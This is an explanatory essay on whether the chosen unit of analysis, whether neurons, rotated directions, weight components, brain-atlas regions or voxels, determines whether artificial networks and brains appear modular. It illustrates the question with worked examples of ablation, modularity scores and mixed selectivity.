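# Does the choice of granularity decide whether neural networks look modular?

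## What counts as a module, and into what units a network can be cut

A neural network is modular, in the everyday sense, if it has parts that do separate jobs, so that someone could study or remove one part and leave the others working. Scholars argued over whether the brain has such parts long before artificial networks existed. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of that debate, credits Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) with reopening it, and says that AI research still has no well-defined notion of a neural module. The question matters in practice because a developer who wants to delete a hazardous skill from a language model, or to watch for it, is assuming that the skill is in a separate part of the network.

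The same network can look modular or not depending on the units used to describe it. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained a recurrent network (one that works through its input step by step and carries a state forward) on eleven short cognitive tasks. For a pair of those tasks, they sorted the neurons by the task each seemed to serve and switched the groups off. This revealed no modules, because the damage to the other task far outweighed any selective effect. They then described the same network's activity along a new set of axes, each a weighted mix of neurons. When they switched off groups of these axes, one group mattered mainly for one task and another group mainly for the other.

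A disagreement like this might come from the size of the parts, the choice of axes, the test a module has to pass, or the procedure used to search for modules. Two papers may differ in several of these at once.

### The parts a transformer comes with

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and everything else in the model reads from it and writes back by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the arithmetic of one layer, leaving out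 a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is a sum over attention heads. Each head looks across the tokens so far, decides how much weight to give each, and copies information from their vectors into the current one. The heads of a layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one token at a time:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

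The matrix W₁ maps the vector to a much longer one, the nonlinear function σ transforms each entry separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron.

These parts vary widely in size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts them in models of two to four billion parameters. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 parts at what the paper calls the component level, where a part is an attention head or a whole MLP block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 at the neuron level.

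### Units that an analyst has to find

Other units are not specified in the architecture. The simplest is a direction, whose value is found by multiplying each number in a layer's activity by a weight and adding up the results. A neuron is the special case in which one number gets all the weight. Several directions together span a subspace, and a full set of them, enough to describe everything the layer does, is a basis. Rotating the basis loses no information, just as positions in a city can be described by northeast and northwest instead of north and east.

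Some bases are better candidates for dividing a network into units than others. Elhage and colleagues (2021) pointed out that rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Its axes should therefore have no special meaning. Inside an MLP block, the function σ acts on each neuron separately, so a similar rotation would change the computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis and usually reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. They add that the axes of a privileged basis may still not be interpretable. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, however, confirms that the residual stream's coordinates do have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm.

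A dictionary feature is a direction learned by a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which may hold far more entries than the layer has neurons. Weight components divide up the network's weights instead of its activity. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a component as a matrix uvᵀ, where v is the direction it reads from its input and u is the direction it writes to its output. Many such components add up to the original weight matrix. They need not follow the architecture's own boundaries, and in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that components in attention layers typically span several heads.

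According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and the nodes of circuits, and the ambiguity reflects real disagreement about what to analyse. Researchers cannot avoid choosing a unit. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) observes that even methods that use no labels assume something about which parts deserve study. It then proposes another unit, a product of two vectors, one for an item and one for the role the item fills.

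Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, surveyed most of these units in a single framework. They treat each as a causal mediator, something that lies between the network's input and its output and on which an analyst can intervene. The importance of a mediator z is its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output on input x, such as the probability of the right answer. The value z takes without intervention is z₁, and the value the analyst sets it to is z₂. Setting z to zero, or to its average over many inputs, is called ablation.

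The formula works for any z, but each type of mediator has different practical trade-offs. Layers are few enough that even a slow method can test them all, but a layer does so many things that locating information in it explains little. An analyst can also test neurons one by one, but n neurons form 2ⁿ sets, which quickly become too many to test. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it "polysemantic". Heads are easy to list but nearly always polysemantic too, and when someone ablates one head, others sometimes take over its function. Rotated directions match human concepts more often. However, there are infinitely many of them, so finding a good one takes an optimisation procedure, which introduces its own confounds. Mueller and colleagues argue that the right mediator depends on the purpose of the study, and they call for standard evaluations that would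 allow fair comparison between types.

### Four things people mean by "modular"

In a graph, a module is a group of nodes with many connections among themselves and few to the outside. The usual measure is the modularity score Q, the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. A high Q does not show what any group does. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes the same point about modules built into the architecture, where separation does not guarantee a meaningful role. Some researchers compute Q from correlated activity instead of wiring. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) did so for a recurrent network trained to separate two chaotic signals while two groups of its neurons shared little information. Q was 0.375. A second index, for how far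 each group fed its own output, averaged only 0.173, against 0.021 without the special training. The two indices have different scales, so they should not be compared directly, but specialisation stayed incomplete in some runs, so clustered activity did not ensure a clean division of labour.

Neuroscientists more often look at selectivity, the degree to which a neuron or a patch of cortex responds to one kind of input or task more than to others. Saha and colleagues rightly call selectivity a proxy, since a response shows that information is present, but later stages may never use it. Bushnaq and colleagues use a related and rather undemanding notion, by which a network is modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. They assume that typical networks meet this condition, since otherwise nobody could decompose them.

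A more demanding sense of "module" requires that an experimenter can remove the parts separately. The standard test is double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955 in the study of brain injuries. If damage to one region impairs speech but not face recognition, speech might simply be more fragile. If damage to another region has the opposite effect, that explanation fails, and the two functions probably rely on different mechanisms. In artificial networks, researchers ablate parts, or remove them, instead of studying injuries. Removing any large set of parts does some harm, so Li and Subramani also remove a random set of the same size and mix of part types, and count only the damage beyond what the random removal causes.

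Finally, people call a network modular when its circuits do not overlap. A circuit is a small set of units, with their connections, that is supposed to be responsible for some behaviour. The textbook case is the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence: having seen "A B" earlier, it predicts B after the next A. One head writes information about each token into the position after it, and a second head uses that trace to find what followed A last time. To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much performance survives:

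faithfulness = performance with only the circuit intact ÷ performance of the whole network

Barez and colleagues call this quantity sufficiency, and other authors use "faithful" to mean other things. The whole network trivially scores 1, so a faithfulness score is of little use without the size of the circuit. The overlap of two circuits A and B is the number of units they share divided by the number in at least one of them, |A∩B| / |A∪B|. Two circuits of 100 units each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or one third. Two random selections, each containing a tenth of all units, would overlap by about 5%, whether the units are heads or neurons.

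Measuring how much two circuits overlap can give a different answer about modularity than testing whether each can be removed separately. Two circuits might share nine tenths of their units, yet each might still have a small unshared part whose loss harms only one task.

### Two neurons, two functions

A layer with two neurons is enough to show most of the difficulty. Let it carry two quantities, a and b, which later parts of the network need for two different functions, and let each neuron hold a mixture:

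h₁ = (a + b)/√2  h₂ = (a − b)/√2

Nothing is lost, since later layers can recover both:

a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2  b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

If a = 3 and b = 1, then h₁ is about 2.83 and h₂ is about 1.41. Setting only h₁ to zero makes the recovery formulas return 1 for a and −1 for b, while setting only h₂ to zero makes them return 2 for both. Both functions therefore receive wrong numbers whichever unit is ablated. Ablating the whole layer makes the formulas return 0 for both.

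The activity along the direction that gives both neurons the same weight, 1/√2, is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which equals a. Removing this direction subtracts a/√2 from each neuron, leaving h₁ = b/√2 and h₂ = −b/√2. The recovery formulas then return 0 for a and the original value of b, so the function that needs b still works. The direction at right angles, with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, carries b, and removing it has the opposite effect, so the two removals form a perfect double dissociation.

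The last two columns below give the share of each quantity's variance that is lost, assuming a and b are independent and have mean zero and equal variance.

| Removed | Value returned for a (true value 3) | Value returned for b (true value 1) | Loss for a | Loss for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron h₁ | 1 | −1 | 50% | 50% |
| Neuron h₂ | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Whole layer | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
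| Direction of a | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Direction of b | 3 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The other measures give the same result. Each neuron correlates as strongly with a as with b, so neither is selective. Circuits made of neurons must include both neurons for a and both for b, so their overlap is 1. In the rotated basis each circuit is a single direction and the overlap is 0, and the circuits in both bases are completely faithful.

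A neuron and a rotated direction have the same granularity, since each is one dimension of a two-dimensional layer. The verdict on modularity changes when we switch from neurons to rotated directions, which changes only the basis, but not when we switch from single neurons to the whole layer, which changes only the granularity. The basis matters only when the analyst cuts the layer into smaller units, because removing the whole layer gives the same result in any basis. This is one reason basis and granularity are easy to confuse. A study that compares layers with dictionary features changes both the granularity and the basis.

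He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply to neural networks the "levels of analysis" of the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A cash register, for example, computes sums, perhaps using a decimal algorithm, perhaps with gears. Choosing a level determines the kind of question one asks, but does not by itself fix the size of the units or their axes.

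The example is easier to analyze than real networks in two ways. The first is that the functions are specified in advance. If the researcher had asked about a + b and a − b instead, the neurons would have been perfect modules and the rotated directions would have mixed the two functions. The same problem can arise outside this example. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a layer that multiplies x by y by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y and taking the difference. Someone who varies x and y one at a time will find that each neuron responds to both, though one could argue that x + y and x − y are the layer's natural features.

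The example also gives the right rotation in advance. In a trained network, researchers have to search for it, and a flexible search may succeed too easily. Saha and colleagues try three kinds of transformation: reordering the neurons, rotating the axes, and applying any invertible linear map whose distortion stays within a limit. A reordering is a special case of a rotation, which is a special case of an invertible map, so separation by a general invertible map is the weakest of the three findings.

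### When there are more features than neurons

Superposition occurs when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with very small networks that had to pass features, in this case independent input numbers, through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, at oblique angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the activation function can filter out some of the interference.

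If a network represents three features in a plane along directions 120 degrees apart, removing the direction of one also removes a quarter of the signal of each of the others. No rotation or other change of basis in that plane makes it possible to remove one feature without affecting the others.

Mixed neurons are therefore ambiguous evidence. They may come from superposition or only from a rotation, as in the two-neuron layer, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Even if superposition occurs, functions may or may not be separable. For example, a hundred features of grammar could share one subspace and a hundred features of meaning another. Every neuron might then be mixed, but an experimenter could still remove grammar and leave meaning intact.

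### Three answers to test

The choice of unit may decide whether a network looks modular. Li and Subramani come close to this view when they conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task and neurons are too fine to characterise the task in general. If this view is right, changing the size of the unit should change whether the network looks modular, even when the basis, the measure and the search method stay fixed.

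Another possibility is that the unit matters alongside those other choices. The two-neuron layer shows that this can happen, since units of equal size gave opposite results, but it is an invented case. Real support would require trained networks in which the result changes while the size of the unit stays the same.

There may instead be one correct unit, which would make every other cut a mistake. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how to carve a network "at its joints", and judge that neurons, heads and layers all fail to do so. Bushnaq and colleagues say that weight components with the right properties would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, though they concede in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes a strict version of this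 view harder to defend. It holds that a unit has a single meaning only if it corresponds to one causal variable and splitting it further would not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain". A unit could then be correct for one purpose and wrong for another. The strict version would hold only if different search methods converged on the same units and those units worked best for every purpose.

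## Brain wiring maps: the modularity score changes with the number of regions

Brain scans allow a fairly clean test of whether granularity changes the modularity score, Q. Researchers can divide one person's scan into a few dozen regions or several hundred and score each version with the same formula. The modules here are groups of densely connected regions.

### How a scan becomes a graph

Diffusion MRI measures the directions in which water moves through brain tissue. Water moves most easily along nerve fibres, so a program can start at a point in the brain and follow the direction of easiest movement until the signal weakens or the path bends too sharply. Each path is called a streamline and is an estimate of the route that fibres take. An atlas then divides the brain into regions. Atlases differ mainly in how many regions they have and in the criterion for drawing them. *Systematic evaluation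 of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* lists the possible criteria as anatomy, shared function or a combination of the two.

The regions become the nodes of a graph. An unweighted edge joins two regions if at least one streamline runs between them, and a weighted edge also records the number of streamlines. Streamlines are indirect evidence of wiring, and tracing programs make systematic errors. Still, an analyst can keep one person's streamlines fixed and swap the atlas, which changes only the region labels at their ends.

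### What Q measures

For a given division of a graph into groups, the modularity score is

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − γ (dₛ/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of edges in the graph and lₛ is the number inside group s. A node's degree is its number of edges, and dₛ is the sum of the degrees in the group. The squared term is the share of edges expected inside the group if edges were placed at random while every node kept its degree. The resolution parameter γ is usually 1, and raising it favours smaller groups. At γ = 1, putting everything in one group gives Q = 0, and no division can score above 1. A graph has too many possible divisions to test them all, so "the modularity of a network" normally means the highest Q that some search procedure found.

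Take four triangles joined in a ring by single edges, which makes 12 nodes and 16 edges. Each triangle has three inner edges and a total degree of 8, so the division into triangles gives

Q = 4 × [3/16 − (8/32)²] = 0.5

If a coarser atlas turns each triangle into one region and the analyst drops the edges inside regions, the network becomes a square with four nodes and four edges. Pairing neighbouring nodes gives a modularity of 2 × [1/4 − (4/8)²] = 0, a single group also gives 0, and every other division scores below zero. If the analyst instead keeps the inner edges as self-loops (edges from a node to itself, which count twice towards its degree), each node still has three inner edges and a degree of 8.

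| Description of the network | Nodes | Edges | Best Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four triangles in a ring | 12 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Each triangle merged, inner edges dropped | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Each triangle merged, inner edges kept as self-loops | 4 | 16 | 0.5 |

In *Size reduction of complex networks preserving modularity*, Arenas, Duch and colleagues proved the general result behind the last row. If the merged network keeps the edges inside each merged group as self-connections, any division of it has exactly the same Q as the corresponding division of the original. The fall from 0.5 to 0 in the example therefore comes entirely from discarding those edges. Brain researchers do discard them. In *Parcellation-induced variation of empirical and simulated brain connectomes*, Domhof, Jung and colleagues (2021) set every region's connections with itself to zero before computing Q.

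Finer cutting can also raise Q in a network with no modules. In a plain ring of n identical nodes, the best division is into arcs of √n nodes each (when √n is a whole number), and it scores 1 − 2/√n. That is 0 for 4 nodes, 0.5 for 16, 0.8 for 100 and 0.9 for 400. The ring of 16 nodes scores as high as the ring of triangles, although it has no modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, derived the same expression as the maximum for any connected network with a given number of edges. They mention a rule of thumb that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules, but warn that a score means little until it is compared with that of a random graph of the same size.

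### The resolution limit

Fortunato and Barthélemy's main result is that maximising Q can hide small modules, however distinct they are. Their example is a ring of 30 cliques, each with five nodes that all connect to one another, with a single edge between neighbouring cliques. The obvious division, one group per clique, gives Q = 0.876. Grouping the cliques in pairs gives 0.888, so a search for the highest Q will return the pairs.

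Neighbouring cliques merge because the modularity score subtracts the number of edges expected by chance. Each clique has a total degree of 22 and the whole ring has 330 edges, so the expected number of edges between two neighbouring cliques is 22 × 22 / 660, or about 0.73. The one real edge between them exceeds that, so merging them raises the score. In a ring of 20 identical cliques, the expected number is 1.1, and the cliques stay separate. In general, when two modules have one edge between them and one edge each to the rest of the network, the search merges them if each has fewer than about √(L/2) inner edges, where L is the number of edges in the whole network. Modules with more connections to their surroundings can be merged even when they are much larger.

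The problem also arises in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which Fortunato and Barthélemy analysed as a graph of 306 neurons and 2,345 connections. The best division had four modules and a modularity score (Q) of 0.402. When they searched within each module, they found 15 smaller groups in total. Each group had more internal connections than chance predicts, but the division into 15 scored only 0.361.

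Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) showed in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that a low γ merges small groups and a high γ splits large ones, so raising γ can replace one error with the other. In test networks whose modules varied widely in size, no value of γ recovered the built-in modules, even when other methods found them easily. Some quality functions avoid the limit, at least under one formal definition. According to *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023), Traag and colleagues proved this for the Constant Potts Model, but their definition does not fully capture the original problem.

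### The same streamlines under four atlases

Wei, Cieslak and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis of human brain structural network construction*, tested how the number of regions affects Q. They used scans of 418 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection, and four versions of one atlas, with 83, 129, 234 and 463 regions. For each person, they changed only the atlas, keeping the same streamlines, the same search procedure (the Louvain algorithm) and γ at 1. Both unweighted and weighted Q rose consistently with the number of regions.

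This is what one would expect if granularity alone can change how modular a network looks. But much of the rise in unweighted Q could be an arithmetic effect of lower edge density. In one representative person, the 83-region network had 1,823 edges, or 54% of all possible pairs, while the 463-region network had 11,341, or 11%. A network of m separate cliques of equal size has Q = 1 − 1/m and contains roughly 1/m of all possible edges. A density of 54% therefore allows about two such groups, with a Q of about 0.5, while 11% allows about nine, with a Q of about 0.9. The resolution limit also changes. In its mildest form, it hides groups with fewer than about 30 internal edges in the coarse network (1.7% of all edges) and about 75 in the fine one (0.7%).

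Two further results fit this explanation. When Wei and colleagues kept the same atlas but traced ten times as many streamlines, the networks became denser and unweighted Q fell slightly. Weighted Q, which uses the streamline counts that unweighted Q ignores, was higher and varied less between atlases. Density probably does not explain everything, though. Wei and colleagues point out that changes with similar effects on density had different effects on the clustering coefficient, a measure of how often a region's neighbours are also connected to each other.

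A finer atlas isn't necessarily more accurate. With 463 regions and 100,000 streamlines, 16.3% of the people had at least one region with no connections at all, which is physiologically impossible. Using a million streamlines and extending the regions slightly into the white matter to catch paths that stopped short reduced that share to 1.67%.

Taylor, Wang and Kaiser (2017), in *Within brain area tractography suggests local modularity using high resolution connectomics*, used far more nodes, about 50,000 per network, each a small triangle of the brain's surface. They found at least five modules inside every area of a standard atlas, structure that a graph with one node per area cannot show. But the main results come from one person's brain, and the researchers added the local wiring themselves, connecting each triangle to its three neighbours because diffusion imaging does not capture such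 short links. Links between neighbours are enough to produce a high Q, as the plain ring shows. Taylor and colleagues compared their scores with those of random networks matched only for nodes and edges. These networks do not keep the links between neighbours, so the comparison cannot show how many of the modules come from the added wiring.

### Where the borders run

Two atlases with the same number of regions can still draw the borders in different places, which is loosely comparable to a change of basis at constant granularity. Domhof and colleagues compared 19 atlases in 200 people. The atlases had 31 to 210 regions and were built by ten different approaches. In structural networks, which are made from streamlines, Q again rose with the number of regions. In functional networks, where an edge is the correlation between two regions' activity while the person rests, Q also depended mostly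 on the number of regions. After they statistically removed the effect of that number, Q differed less between atlases, so granularity mattered more than the borders did.

Litwińczuk, Muhlert and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of brain parcellation on prediction performance*, found an exception. They applied five atlases, with 93, 166, 184, 246 and 278 regions, to 249 people. The atlas with 166 regions gave a high Q in structural networks and a low one in functional networks. Its size cannot easily explain this, since it falls well within the range of the others. It was the only atlas with borders drawn from anatomy, which may be why it suited the wiring better than the activity. One atlas is weak evidence for that explanation, but the result shows that the same regions can make a brain look comparatively modular in one kind of network and not in another.

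### Which claims survive a change of atlas

A researcher may care less about a person's score than about whether it is higher than someone else's. Wei and colleagues therefore ranked the 418 people by Q under each atlas and correlated the rankings.

| Atlases compared (regions) | Rank correlation, unweighted Q | Rank correlation, weighted Q |
|---|---|---|
| 83 and 129 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 83 and 234 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
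| 83 and 463 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 129 and 234 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 129 and 463 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 234 and 463 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

People's ranking by unweighted Q stays largely the same when the number of regions changes. It is much more stable than their ranking by clustering coefficient, for which the correlation between the coarsest and finest atlas was only 0.20. Still, if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.79 means that about one pair of people in five changes order. Domhof and colleagues, who used weighted networks and atlases of quite different origins, found that individual differences in structural Q were less consistent across atlases than those in functional Q. Rankings therefore seem most reliable when the atlases are versions of one another.

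Scores are also fairly repeatable when the atlas stays the same. In *Test-retest reliability of modular-relevant analysis in brain functional network*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2022) analysed two sets of functional scans from 45 people, taken about 140 days apart, using atlases of 90, 217 and 1,024 regions. With the Louvain algorithm, the reliability of individual Q was "good" for all three atlases, which on their scale means an intraclass correlation between 0.6 and 0.8. With Infomap, another search method, it was only "moderate". The maps of the modules were less consistent. In one person whose maps they displayed, the 90-region atlas put a large frontal area in a different functional system than their reference map did.

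These results support comparing Q between people or groups only when the atlas, tracing settings, γ and search method are the same. A Q of 0.6 alone does not show that a brain is highly modular, and a score from an 83-region study cannot be compared with one from a 463-region study. The same limits apply when researchers use Q to cluster the neurons of artificial networks. Comparing each score with that of a matched random network might ease these limits. *The human brain connectome weighted by the myelin content* reports that normalised versions of two whole-network measures other than Q held steady across atlases of 100 to 900 regions, although the location of the most connected regions seemed to shift.

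Even when people are compared using a single atlas, the result may not hold with another. According to *Static and Dynamic Measures of Human Brain Connectivity*, Cohen and D'Esposito found that people's modularity correlated with their performance on a simple finger-tapping task when they used an anatomical atlas, but not when they used a functional one. Wei and colleagues advise researchers to build the networks at several scales and check that a difference between groups is stable before interpreting it. The large studies described here, by Wei, Domhof, Litwińczuk, Wen and their colleagues, all used data from the Human Connectome Project, so their agreement is not independent replication.

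## The cortex: specialised regions, mixed neurons

A brain atlas treats each region as a single node, so it doesn't show whether the region has a specialised function or whether the individual neurons inside it do. The best-known debate about whether regions are specialised concerns faces.

### The face area

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, to compare people's responses to faces and other objects. In most participants, a patch in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded more strongly to faces. They named it the fusiform face area and described it as a module for face perception.

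Four years later, James Haxby and colleagues measured the pattern of activity across a larger stretch of the same cortex. They showed people faces, cats, houses and several kinds of man-made object, and split each person's data in half. A category's pattern in one half usually resembled its pattern in the other half more than it resembled the patterns for other categories. This held even when they left out the voxels (the small cubes in which a scanner measures activity) that responded most to that category. So cortex that responds only weakly to faces still carries information about them, and the face area carries information about other things.

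Both results can hold because they come from different measures. Suppose a voxel's response is 10 to faces, 4 to shoes and 5 to chairs. It is face-selective by Kanwisher's measure, which compares the strength of responses. Haxby's measure can use any repeatable difference, so the same voxel also helps to tell shoes from chairs. A neighbouring voxel that responds at 2 to faces and 3 to everything else helps to identify faces too, even though it responds less to them.

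Lesions are better evidence of whether the brain uses the information, which neither measure shows. Damage in and around the fusiform gyrus, usually on the right side, can leave people unable to recognise faces although they still recognise most objects. In 1997, Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann described a man with the opposite problem, who recognised faces normally but had great trouble with objects. Together, the two conditions form a double dissociation, which supports a separate mechanism for faces. They are weaker evidence of its exact location, because strokes and injuries seldom follow the borders of a functional area.

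Electrical stimulation is more precise. In 2012 Parvizi and colleagues passed current through electrodes over face-selective sites in a patient's fusiform gyrus. The patient reported that the face of the person in front of him became distorted, while objects looked largely unchanged. This links the sites to face perception but doesn't rule out that they also have other functions.

### Several kinds of tuning inside one area

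A finer description of these areas supports parts of both accounts. van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, analysed scans of four people who had each looked at 10,000 photographs. They took the face area and two similar areas that prefer bodies and scenes, and wrote each voxel's response as a sum of a few "dimensions":

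response of voxel v to image i ≈ Σ_d W(i, d) × H(d, v)

W(i, d) is how strongly image i drives dimension d, and H(d, v) is how much that dimension contributes to voxel v. Neither can be negative, so dimensions can add to one another but can't cancel each other out. The researchers chose the number of dimensions by how well the fit predicted held-out data, repeated the fit 100 times from random starting points, and kept the dimensions that recurred in all four people.

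| Area | Dimensions shared by all four people | Share of response variance they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Face area | 8 | 33% |
| Body area | 20 | 39% |
| Scene area | 10 | 29% |

In each area the most consistent dimensions matched the preferred category, but the face area also had dimensions for animals, food and text. More selective voxels did not reliably respond to fewer dimensions. The correlation between selectivity and narrow tuning was 0.23 in the face area, which was not statistically significant, and close to zero in the other two. This gives little reason to think that the face area's extra dimensions came from drawing its border too widely and including voxels with only a weak preference for faces.

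Most dimensions formed distinct clusters within an area, and many reappeared elsewhere. For example, a face dimension found in the body area also appeared in the face area and in a patch of frontal cortex. Sites selective for a finer category also need not lie within the region selective for the coarser one. *Heterogeneous Redistribution of Facial Subcategory Information Within and Outside the Face-Selective Domain* reports that, in monkeys, sites selective for human faces or for left-facing views lay both inside and outside the face-selective region.

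Each voxel in these scans was 1.8 mm across and held roughly a hundred thousand neurons. A voxel that responds to faces and food might therefore contain two groups of specialists, or neurons that each respond to both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires recordings from single neurons, and van Dyck and colleagues leave open what happens at finer scales. They also caution that forbidding negative values may favour solutions in which each voxel has few dimensions, so the method may partly explain why the voxels look so selective.

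### Fourteen thousand mouse neurons

The largest test so far is *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* by Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), a preprint later published in *Nature*, in July 2026. They asked whether neurons fall into groups with similar responses ("categorical" selectivity) or vary without clear grouping. The recordings covered 43 regions of the cortex and came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose labs all train mice on the same task. The preprint's main analysis used 13,733 neurons, while the abstract of a talk on the work, CNRS's *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), reports over 14,000.

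The mice turned a wheel to bring a visual pattern to the centre of a screen. In some blocks of trials the pattern appeared on the left 80% of the time, and in others on the right. For each neuron, Posani and colleagues fitted a model that predicted its activity from eight variables: the type of block, the side and contrast of the pattern, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of wheel, whiskers and tongue. They added up each variable's effect over the trial, which gave eight numbers per neuron. Each neuron is then a point in an eight-dimensional space, and the question is whether the points from a region form separate clumps. They left out neurons whose activity the model predicted poorly, and regions with fewer than 50 neurons remaining.

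The researchers sorted the points into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. The silhouette score then measured how much closer each neuron was to its own cluster than to neurons outside it. But k-means returns clusters for any data, and a long, thin cloud can yield clusters that look distinct even if it has no gaps. So the researchers also generated artificial populations with the same number of neurons, drawn from a single Gaussian (a smooth cloud with one centre) with the same mean and covariance as the real data. They clustered these populations in the same way. They counted a region as categorical only if its score was clearly higher than those of the artificial populations.

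In one prefrontal region, the anterior cingulate, the algorithm found what looked like a whisker-movement group and a group for side and choice, but the artificial populations scored just as well.

| Neurons tested together | More clustered than a single smooth cloud? |
|---|---|
| Primary visual area | Yes |
| Primary auditory area | Yes |
| Upper-limb part of the primary touch area | Yes |
| Each of the other regions tested | No |
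| Unclustered somatomotor regions, pooled | Yes (z ≈ 7) |
| Unclustered medial regions, pooled | Yes (z ≈ 5) |
| Unclustered lateral regions, pooled | No |
| Unclustered prefrontal regions, pooled | No |
| All unclustered regions, pooled | Yes |

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the real score exceeded the average artificial one. Clustering also weakened with distance from the primary senses, when regions were ranked by their wiring (rank correlation −0.63). Describing neurons by their average firing in 16 combinations of conditions, with no fitted model, gave almost the same correlation (−0.62).

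In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, a release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Posani compares the result to a map of voters' opinions, with clear blocs from a distance and a mixture of views close up. The comparison is apt, but the rows of the table differ in how much of the cortex the neurons come from, not in granularity, since the unit is always a single neuron. Neurons in different regions differ, so pooling the regions produces clumps that no region has by itself.

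Pooling also makes the test more sensitive. The artificial scores vary less when there are more neurons, so even a weak tendency to cluster can reach significance. This may explain some of the contrast between single regions and pools, but it cannot explain all of it, because the pooled prefrontal and lateral neurons still showed no significant clustering.

The clusters in the primary areas were not modules in any strong sense. Those in the visual area depended on contrast, but also on block type, whisker movement and the mouse's choice. The study measured only selectivity and silenced no neurons, so it does not show whether any group of neurons is separately removable. Posani and colleagues consider the task the main limitation, because it is fairly simple and the mice had practised it heavily and learned no other. They cite work on artificial recurrent networks in which simple tasks did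 not need clusters of neurons but complex tasks did.

### What mixed neurons are good for

A neuron has mixed selectivity if more than one task variable affects its firing. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) write in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that the benefit comes from nonlinear mixing, where the response to a combination of variables is more than the sum of their separate effects.

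Four pictures illustrate why: a red circle, a red square, a black circle and a black square. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for black, and let s be 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. There are three ways to split the pictures into two pairs: by colour, by shape, or by putting the red circle with the black square and the red square with the black circle. A linear readout, a simple model of what a downstream neuron can do, takes a weighted sum of the responses and compares it with a threshold.

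| Responses of the neurons | Splits a linear readout can make |
|---|---|
| c and s | 2 of 3 |
| (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2 | 2 of 3 |
| c, s and c × s | 3 of 3 |

With only c and s, the third split is impossible. If the weights are p and q, the red circle gives p + q and the black square gives −p − q. These average 0, so if both exceed the threshold, 0 must exceed it too. The other two pictures give p − q and q − p, which also average 0, so if both fall below the threshold, 0 must fall below it. No threshold satisfies both conditions. The neurons in the second row are mixed, but they only rotate the first row's axes, like the two-neuron layer described earlier, and this makes no new splits possible. A neuron that computes c × s lifts the four pictures out of their common plane, which makes every split possible.

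Posani and colleagues measured each region's "shattering dimensionality", the share of possible splits that a linear readout can make. They counted a readout as successful if it was right at least 65% of the time, and by that standard the share was above 0.9 in nearly every region. They included only the combinations of conditions that a region distinguished at all, which ranged from 5 of the 16 to all 16. A high share would give an animal flexibility, because it could take on a new task by using the existing activity and changing only the readout.

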